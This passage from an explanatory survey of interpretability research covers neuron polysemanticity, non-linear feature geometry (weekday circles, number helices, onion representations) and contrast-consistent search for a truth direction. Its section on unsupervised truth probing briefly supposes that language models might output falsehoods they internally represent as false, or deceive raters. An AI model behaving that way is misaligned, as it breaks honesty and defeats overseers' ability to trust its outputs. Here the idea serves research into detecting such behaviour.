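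On this account, many responses that seem unrelated develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this neuron detects one thing or several is a matter of judgment, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on such judgments and on how many weak activations one counts.

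In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used tests that depend less on such judgments. They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many small "expert" networks. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Given short written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell texts that activated a neuron from random texts with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

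*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that tested 23 open models, measured how many neurons each model needs per token to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that lists the important neurons therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand. The reply did not test the 90 percent estimate.

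In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated kinds of text, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact.

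### A neuron is also a direction

These findings weaken the argument from polysemantic neurons to superposition, but they are compatible with the claim that features are directions. A single neuron is one axis in the space of neuron activations, and its output vector gives a direction in the residual stream. If most neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, researchers could read many feature directions from the model's weights instead of training an autoencoder to estimate them. It would also be more feasible to list a model's features and check for dangerous ones, though the list could still omit anything that depends on many neurons together.

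The residual stream would still be crowded. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If only a tenth of them stood for distinct concepts, there would still be 11 concepts per dimension. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs much more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

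Finding clean neurons also doesn't settle whether a broad concept such as truth has a single direction. That direction could be a sum of many neurons' output vectors, and a probe on the residual stream could find it even if no single neuron represented truth. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained probe is therefore still the better choice in most cases for detecting a concept that people can label, even if the neurons are easy to understand.

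## Days of the week, numbers and positions: concepts that are not single directions

According to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents all its features as directions. A single clear exception would disprove this, and researchers have proposed several since 2024. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and some small recurrent networks use the length of a vector, rather than its direction, to mark a token's position in a sequence.

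### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the days evenly on a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0).

| Day | Position | Step to the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (−0.38, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.85, 0.19) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.68, −0.54) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0, −0.87) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | (0.68, −0.54) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.85, 0.19) |
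| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | (0.38, 0.78) |

The days of the week need a second dimension because the week repeats. On a line, each day would be a single number, and moving forward one day would have to add the same amount c every time. Seven steps from Monday lead back to Monday, so 7c = 0. Then c is 0, and all seven days would be the same number. In a plane, moving forward one day is a rotation by about 51 degrees, and seven of these rotations make a full turn.

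Adding a fixed vector cannot reproduce this rotation. Adding the step from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday's position gives (−0.60, 1.76), far outside the circle. But a rotation is multiplication by a matrix, so "the next day" still fits the formula W s + b that Hernandez and colleagues used for relations between facts.

A linear probe can still distinguish Monday from the other days. With weights (1, 0), its output is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 classifies every day correctly. Each of the other six days has a similar probe, whose weights point from the center to that day. A perfect probe for Monday is therefore not evidence that Monday has its own dimension.

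If the days of the week lie in order around a circle, a linear probe cannot detect some sets of days, such as "Monday or Thursday". The probe would have to be above its threshold at Monday and Thursday and below it at Tuesday and Friday. A linear probe that is on one side of its threshold at two points is on that side everywhere on the line between them. The line from Monday to Thursday crosses the line from Tuesday to Friday, so the probe would have to be both above and below its threshold where they cross.

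### Features that do not split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Any two features make a two-dimensional picture when plotted together, so they first had to define what makes a feature truly two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

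- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of separate groups, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. An example might be dog breeds, if each breed has its own axis and a text about one breed has zeros on all the others.

A multi-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts, or into a mixture of separate distributions, one of which has fewer dimensions. The circle of days can't be split into independent parts however we rotate the axes, because knowing one coordinate greatly narrows the possible values of the other.

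The second test is harder to apply. Taken literally, it would arguably make seven exact points reducible, because a line through any two of the days contains two sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues use two graded measures instead. The first is the smallest amount of information that one part gives about the other under any rotation, and the second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. They concede that this makes irreducibility a matter of degree and possibly subjective.

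To find candidates for features that are not single directions, Engels and colleagues grouped similar vectors that sparse autoencoders had learned. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many vectors that point to different parts of it, and these vectors are more similar to each other than to the autoencoder's other vectors. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two measures combined. They found few other groups they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

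They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too but can't do these calculations with them. It got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as random guessing would.

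For the intervention, they reduced the activation at the word "Monday" to its five main directions of variation and fitted a linear map from these to the day's position on the circle,

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

where k is the number of the day. To change Monday to Friday, they wrote Friday's position into this plane and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. Then they measured how far the model's preference moved from the old answer to the new one.

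In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about Friday. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on each point's angle.

They also repeated the edit with a plane that the autoencoder had found at layer 8, which was chosen without using labelled days. At that layer, it shifted the difference between the two answers' scores by an average of 2.01, slightly less than the 2.58 from the plane fitted to labels. But when they moved both planes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a shift of 2.32, while the fitted plane had no useful effect. This makes it less likely that the circle is a product of the fitting.

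### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" is shifted slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which would suggest that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt this interpretation. For clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

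In a more direct test, their steering experiment gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's activation halfway along the ring toward a neighboring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the ring, from "late" to "early", shifted it by 1.8 hours, and the opposite move shifted it by 1.1 hours the other way. So the time of day does seem to have something like its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the plane of the days.

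The gaps between days don't seem to represent uncertainty either. As a prompt became less certain about which of two days it meant ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation moved towards the center of the circle but stayed close to the line from the center to one of the days. In web text, the context shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the days formed seven separate clusters.

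Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven distinct states arranged in a circle. They caution that weekdays are themselves discrete, so other concepts, such as colors, might behave differently. They also cite a 2026 finding by Feucht and others that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. That finding is compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues, which show that a model reads the day from the circle but don't show that it adds days by rotating.

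### Numbers on a helix

The evidence for computation with angles is better for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a generalized helix. Lee and colleagues list the models as GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A simple helix gives the number a the coordinates

(a, cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10)).

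In a helix with a period of ten, the first coordinate grows with the number, and the other two go around a circle once every ten numbers, so they depend only on the last digit. A generalized helix has several such circles with different periods.

The models add with what Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. On a circle with a period of 10, the number 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, or half a turn after one full turn, and this is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. To get there from the coordinates, a network can use

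cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

This requires multiplying coordinates, which no weighted sum can do.

A model could also add the first coordinates and ignore the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use the circles for accuracy, and their preliminary results indicate that GPT-J would add considerably less accurately without the circles, because its linear representation of numbers is noisy. For example, if the first coordinate gives 15.6, rounding produces the wrong answer, 16, but a circle that gives 5 as the last digit would correct it to 15.

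Each coordinate of the helix is still a number that a linear probe can read. The helix contradicts the strong form only if "the value of the number" has to be one feature. A defender could say that the model has several features, one for size and two for each circle, much as "mine" and "yours" replaced black and white in Othello-GPT. But here the two features for each circle would depend on each other, because cos² + sin² is always 1, and the definition of irreducible features is meant to rule out such a split.

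### A circle made of twelve months

Three papers from 2026 explain curved shapes in ways that keep some version of the hypothesis. Peng and colleagues preserve the most of it by keeping features one-dimensional. Their uniqueness theorem assumes that every activation in a model is a sum of at most K vectors from a list of M, that no two different short sums give the same activation, and that the inputs thoroughly explore every combination of K features. Under these assumptions, no other list of this kind can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K vectors per input, and a list with fewer than M vectors needs at least 2K of them for some inputs.

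To show why combined features are a poor substitute for their parts, they imagine a person who often sees a tree next to a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. The word is handy for the pair, but without a word for "tree", the person has to describe a tree on its own as "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk".

If such a list exists, it should also account for the circle formed by the dates of the year. Peng and colleagues took the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and picked twelve month-related features from an autoencoder trained on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns texts into vectors. They recorded how active each feature was for each date and ignored the features' directions. The dates again formed a circle when plotted on the two main components of these twelve numbers.

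This can happen because the features overlap. If the January feature is also somewhat active for dates in December and February, and the other months' features overlap in the same way, neighboring months are closer together than distant ones, and the best two-dimensional picture of the twelve months is a circle. If each date activated only its own month's feature, all pairs of months would be equally far apart and there would be no circle.

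This shows that a circle is compatible with one-dimensional features, but it doesn't show that the model is built from them. Peng and colleagues chose the twelve features by looking for ones that worked, and they did not edit any of them to see how the model would respond. They have not yet tested the theory on a language model's residual stream, but they name this as a next step.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain why month vectors would overlap in the first place. They trained a small network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues had used for superposition, but with real text. Each input had 10,000 entries, which recorded which common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. The network had to compress this list, for example to 1,000 numbers, and rebuild it. Leaving out the ReLU, its reading of word i is

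|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ,

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and the sum runs over all the other words.

If words appeared independently, this sum would be noise, and the network would perform best by keeping it small. But overlap can help when words often appear together, as "Christmas" and "December" do in Vompa's example. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the month vectors formed a circle in calendar order.

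The vectors for the twelve months also overlapped, but a linear decoder could still recover each one, which Prieto and colleagues call linear superposition. The decoder explained 98 percent of the variation in the months. But in the version of the network with 800 numbers, only the 522 most frequent words passed a looser test for linear superposition, while 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. The circle of months also faded when the network had more numbers, because the month vectors became nearly perpendicular.

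Correlations can't explain every circle, because small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like a clock) also arrange numbers in circles, even though their training data contains each pair of numbers only once and has no correlations. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something, such as the word "March", is present, from value-coding features, which record a quantity, such as a cosine or a latitude. The modular addition network needs sines and cosines for its calculation, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

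The network still answered 94 percent of the questions correctly when only the directions for these values were kept, but 3 percent when only those directions were removed. The helix of numbers in language models looks more like this second kind, since the models use it to add.

### Rays and curved pieces

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, allow both kinds of feature in one formula:

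h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + p₁ + p₂ + …

Each a is a positive strength and each c is a fixed direction, so these terms lie on rays from the origin. Each p is a point on a curved piece, such as a circle. Mackey and colleagues call this the weak linear representation hypothesis, though it differs from Smith's weak form, which is only the claim that some features are directions.

Features on a ray and features on a circle differ in their tangent space, the set of directions in which an activation can move slightly and still be one that the model produces. A feature on a ray can get stronger or weaker, which moves the activation along the ray. When a feature lies on a circle, the activation can only move at a right angle to the line from the center.

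For example, let the first two numbers of an activation give the position on a circle and the third give the strength of praise. At (1, 0, 2), the activation can move along the circle in the direction (0, 1, 0) or along the ray in the direction (0, 0, 1). Projecting the activation onto these two directions gives (0, 0, 2), the praise, and leaves (1, 0, 0), the position on the circle.

The method worked well on a small network that Mackey and colleagues had trained to do modular addition and rebuild a short list of numbers at the same time. With only the tangent part kept, the network could still rebuild the list but added no better than chance. With only the rest kept, it could add but was much worse at rebuilding the list.

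In language models, they measured how well each part, translated into tokens, revealed the intermediate steps of a task. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part did at least as well as the whole activation on all six test sets. In arithmetic, the other part did better than the whole for OLMo 2 7B, while each part alone did worse than the whole for Llama 3.2 3B. This fits the view that most readable features are rays and that arithmetic is an exception.

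The separation is exact for a circle around the origin, but for other curves it is approximate, and the tangent part can include some of what it should exclude. The method also assumes that a feature can vary continuously. If the weekdays are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, there are no small moves from Monday towards Tuesday, so the ring has no tangent.

### One plane or twelve directions

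Olah distinguished the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they combine by addition. Peng and colleagues defend both. Mackey and colleagues accept only the claim about addition, as do Engels and colleagues, who propose that activations are sums of many low-dimensional irreducible features, each in its own subspace nearly perpendicular to the others.

Giving up the first claim weakens the hypothesis considerably. Without a limit on the curved pieces, one could call the whole set of activations a single curved piece, and the formula would fit any network. The formula is informative only if each piece has few dimensions and the pieces vary largely independently.

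Texts that mention two months could help show whether a model represents the months as points on one circle or as twelve separate directions. On a circle, March is opposite September and June is opposite December, so the vectors in each pair add up to (0, 0). If the model had only the circle's plane, it would represent both pairs identically. With twelve separate directions, the sums would differ, and activating the March and September features together should make the model behave as if the text had mentioned both months.

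The theory of Peng and colleagues requires concepts like the months to take up more than a plane. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the theory's condition that different short sums give different activations. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, the months do take up more than a plane, because two numbers could not carry twelve separately readable months. The circle there is a two-dimensional projection of a higher-dimensional arrangement, and the months are still represented by one-dimensional features.

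For language models the evidence is less clear. Engels and colleagues' edit worked with the plane alone, which favors a two-dimensional feature. But their prompts contained only one day each, and later layers could decode a single day from its position on the circle even if they normally used seven separate directions. A more informative test would leave the plane unchanged and edit only the rest of the activation. If this changed the answer from Monday's to Friday's, the plane would not be the whole representation.

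### Positions stored by length

None of the three accounts covers onion representations, which Csordás, Manning and colleagues found in gated recurrent units (GRUs) and described in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and uses gates to set how much of its state each new token overwrites. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order.

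A toy version needs only one number. Let token A be +1 and token B be −1, and multiply the first token by 4, the second by 2 and the third by 1. The state for a sequence is the sum:

| Sequence | State | Sequence | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 7 | BAA | −1 |
| AAB | 5 | BAB | −3 |
| ABA | 3 | BBA | −5 |
| ABB | 1 | BBB | −7 |

All eight states differ, so no information is lost. The sign of the state gives the first token. Subtracting that token's contribution leaves a number whose sign gives the second, and repeating the step gives the third. But no linear probe can recover the second token from the state, because that token is A at 7 and 5, B at 3 and 1, A at −1 and −3, and B at −5 and −7.

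Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of replacing tokens in the state. The first assumes that each position has its own subspace, the second that each pair of neighboring tokens has one, and the third that positions differ in scale, as in the toy version. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Numbers in the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
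|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated 95 and 97 percent of sequences correctly, so they had stored the tokens. The search for subspaces succeeded in equally small networks that solved the task without receiving their own previous outputs, so the method is unlikely to fail just because a network is this small. The gates' behavior also fits the onion account. In the network with 64 numbers, the gates closed gradually and together, so each later token entered at a smaller scale. In the largest network, they closed sharply at different times and gave each position its own part of the state.

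In the toy version, the state is still a sum and offsets are still constant (changing the second token from A to B always subtracts 4), but linear reading fails. Features no longer correspond to distinct directions, because "A in first place" and "A in second place" point the same way and differ only in length. In Olah's version of the hypothesis, length represents only how intense a feature is.

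This also means that none of the three replies applies to the onion. Peng and colleagues require vectors that point in different directions, and Mackey and colleagues require nearly perpendicular pieces. Correlations can't explain the onion, because the tokens were random.

The onion representation therefore refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny, the task was artificial, and the larger networks found a linear solution. But the small networks seem to have used vector length because they had too few dimensions, and a language model's residual stream also has to hold many features in limited dimensions. A search limited to directions or subspaces would miss any such features there, as it did in the small GRUs.

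## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth without labels

Researchers could label the squares of an Othello board or the days of the week because they knew the right answers. Truth is harder to label because people don't know the answers to some questions and get others wrong. A probe trained on their labels may track what people believe instead of what the model represents as true.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched for a truth direction without labels. They were concerned that training can lead a model to output falsehoods even when it represents the truth internally. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may write errors that the raters don't notice. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), therefore ignores the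 model's output. It relies on the logical fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

### The algorithm

Burns and colleagues wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activation at the last token.

The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, of which the first depends on the final word and the second on whether the answer is correct:

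| Text | Activation | After subtraction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.9 |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (3, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.9 |

The averages are (3, 0) for "Yes" and (−3, 0) for "No", so only the second number still varies after the subtraction. In a real model many other things vary too, and a linear probe has to find the right direction. The probe turns an activation x into a probability:

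p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probabilities in the table come from θ = (0, 2.2) and b = 0.

Training looks for the θ and b with the smallest average loss. If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" version of a question and p₋ the one for the "No" version, the loss is the sum of two terms:

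- consistency: [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]²
- confidence: min(p₊, p₋)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, and the confidence term penalizes that.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

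To answer a question, CCS averages p₊ and 1 − p₋ and says "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because scoring a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.1 gives the same loss as the reverse. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions. They also proposed identifying the ends without labels by joining two statements from opposite ends with "and". One of the two is false, so the combined statement is false too, and its position would show which end means "false".

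### Accuracy and misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, common sense and questions about short passages. They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, which are the answers the model's output favors when it is given no examples. For these answers, they adjusted the threshold so that half fell on each side. They left T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

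CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for zero-shot answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. The gain over zero-shot was largest for T5 (from 58.8 to 71.5 percent), while for RoBERTa CCS did slightly worse than zero-shot. Rewording the prompt changed the accuracy of CCS about half as much as it changed zero-shot accuracy.

In the test closest to its goal, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* prefixes the prompt with questions and absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The prefix had little effect on most models. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

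The direction seems to stay accurate while the output goes wrong. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the errors, rather than imitation of falsehoods. CCS's accuracy held up when they read activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input, but fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent when they used the decoder, which produces the output. They did not test models that lie.

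A simpler method did almost as well. Burns and colleagues subtracted each "No" activation from its "Yes" partner and took the direction along which these differences varied most (the first principal component). This scored 70.1 percent without requiring any probabilities to add up to 1. Most of the success therefore seems to come from pairing the texts and subtracting the averages, and little from that requirement.

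### The distractor objection

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent.

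Their second theorem starts from any existing probe. Pick the questions on which its answers should change, and replace both probabilities p with 1 − p for those questions. The new probe gives the desired answers and has the same loss. (This requires a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, since the original favors low ones.)

The theorems do not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. In the toy model, suppose each question also ends with "Banana" or "Shed". If "Banana" only added a fixed vector to both versions of a question, a probe along that vector would give both versions the same probability, and the consistency term would rule it out. A linear probe can track the word and stay consistent only if the step from "No" to "Yes" differs between texts with "Banana" and texts with "Shed".

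Suppose a third number in the activation is 2 for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and −2 for the other two combinations. Weights of (0, 0, 1.1) then give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same as for truth. The nonzero weight is only half as large as the one needed for truth, because this number varies twice as much. So CCS can find any property that changes the offset between the two answers, and it may well find a prominent one first.

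Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens, using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of T5. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. In Chinchilla, the accuracy of the unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent. The method based on principal components identified the inserted word instead. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did so with 100 percent accuracy.

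Next, the researchers inserted a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the direction might represent only whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer, rather than the opinion itself.

A third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states an opinion on the question. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, but these probes still did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

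A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the models still represented the correct answers, but the unsupervised search's criterion did not favor them. Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and check. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model would predict internet text better if it represented what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth.

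Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced the preference for prominent features to the loss. They trained probes on five datasets using only one of the loss's two terms at a time. The confidence term alone gave accuracies between 81 and 100 percent, while the consistency term alone gave only 60 to 70 percent. Confident probabilities need large projections, so the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. This helps when truth is the most prominent difference between the two answers but hurts otherwise.

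### What would make the direction a belief

A direction that matches the truth on every test question may still not represent what the model believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

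Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know, such as the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. The accuracy of CCS varies widely by subject. In Llama-2-7B, Schouten and Bloem measured 99 percent for cities but 54 percent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. High accuracy is better evidence from CCS than from an ordinary probe because CCS does not train on labels. But high accuracy can't show whether CCS has found truth or a property that coincides with truth on the test questions, such as being "true and easily verifiable online".

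Coherence requires that beliefs fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, it should also believe the two statements joined by "and", in either order. Rephrasing a statement shouldn't change whether the model believes it. CCS enforces only a small part of this, the relation between "Yes" and "No". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that CCS failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. They also regard coherence as too weak on its own, since a property like "believed by most Westerners" can satisfy it.

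Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that CCS does this. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy across the datasets, as good as training on each one separately, although the researchers still subtracted each dataset's own averages. Two studies of labelled probes give reason for caution. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions change with the layer, the task and the instructions. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), the directions for different kinds of questions were nearly perpendicular in two of three small models.

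The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If an edit moves its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should become more likely to choose the newspaper. Burns and colleagues made no such edits, so they did not test this standard.

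Testing whether a model uses its representation of truth is harder than testing whether an Othello model uses its representation of the board. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things, so researchers need to know what the model is trying to do before they can predict how editing the representation will change its output.

CCS therefore partly meets the first three standards, and whether it meets the fourth remains an open question. The evidence shows that its direction is a useful predictor of correct answers on some datasets, but does not establish that it represents the model's beliefs.

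### Unsupervised search since 2024

Later work has tried to keep probes from picking up distractors. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately, so that a difference between groups, such as "Banana" versus "Shed", has less influence on the probe.

Schouten and Bloem replaced the probe's training with a direct calculation. Along a truth direction, the two activations for a question should be opposites, so their sum should vary little between questions, even though the activations vary a lot. Their method ranks all directions by how well they fit this pattern. It needs no random starting weights and was about as accurate as CCS wherever CCS was reliable.

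The ranking can also reveal a distractor. On COPA, a dataset about likely causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run at 68 percent. The researchers recognized the first direction by reading examples and the second by checking it against labels, so the calculation yields several candidates, but a person still has to decide which one is truth.

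*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method uses the model's output probabilities instead of looking for a direction in its activations. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way, without human labels, performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such results by treating the pretrained model as a guide to which sets of answers are plausible. These results make the approach promising for training, but they give no evidence for or against a truth direction.

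In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and other methods, including a relative of the label search that needs less compute, on Llama 3.1 models under less favorable conditions. The first experiments used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On statements by politicians and others, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning better than factual correctness, even when the prompt was about correctness.

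In a further test, CCS did at least as well with a training set of only wrong solutions as with a balanced one, but clearly worse with only correct solutions. This matters for tasks such as finding malicious code, where almost every available example is harmless. In another test, most methods were about as confident about political value judgments as about mathematics, although only the mathematics has a definite answer.

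Canavan and colleagues tried normalizing by cluster and combining many probes, but neither reliably solved these problems. They warn that failures may go unnoticed, because people most need unsupervised methods for questions whose answers they can't check.

Researchers still use CCS as a point of comparison. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in model output, includes it but uses labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". Other work keeps the paired texts but trains with labels. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) added "True" or "False" to a model's own answers and trained probes to recognize whether the added word was right. On new questions from the dataset used for training, the best linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71 in three small models, and the best non-linear probes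 reached 0.69 to 0.76. Even with labels, a single direction missed some information about whether an answer was correct.

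## True and false statements: how general a truth direction is

Researchers can label thousands of simple, undisputed statements, such as "Paris is in France", as true or false with few mistakes. They can then train a probe on some topics and test it on others. If a probe trained on sentences about cities still works on a new topic, it probably relies on something more general than a pattern in those sentences.

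### A classifier tested on new topics

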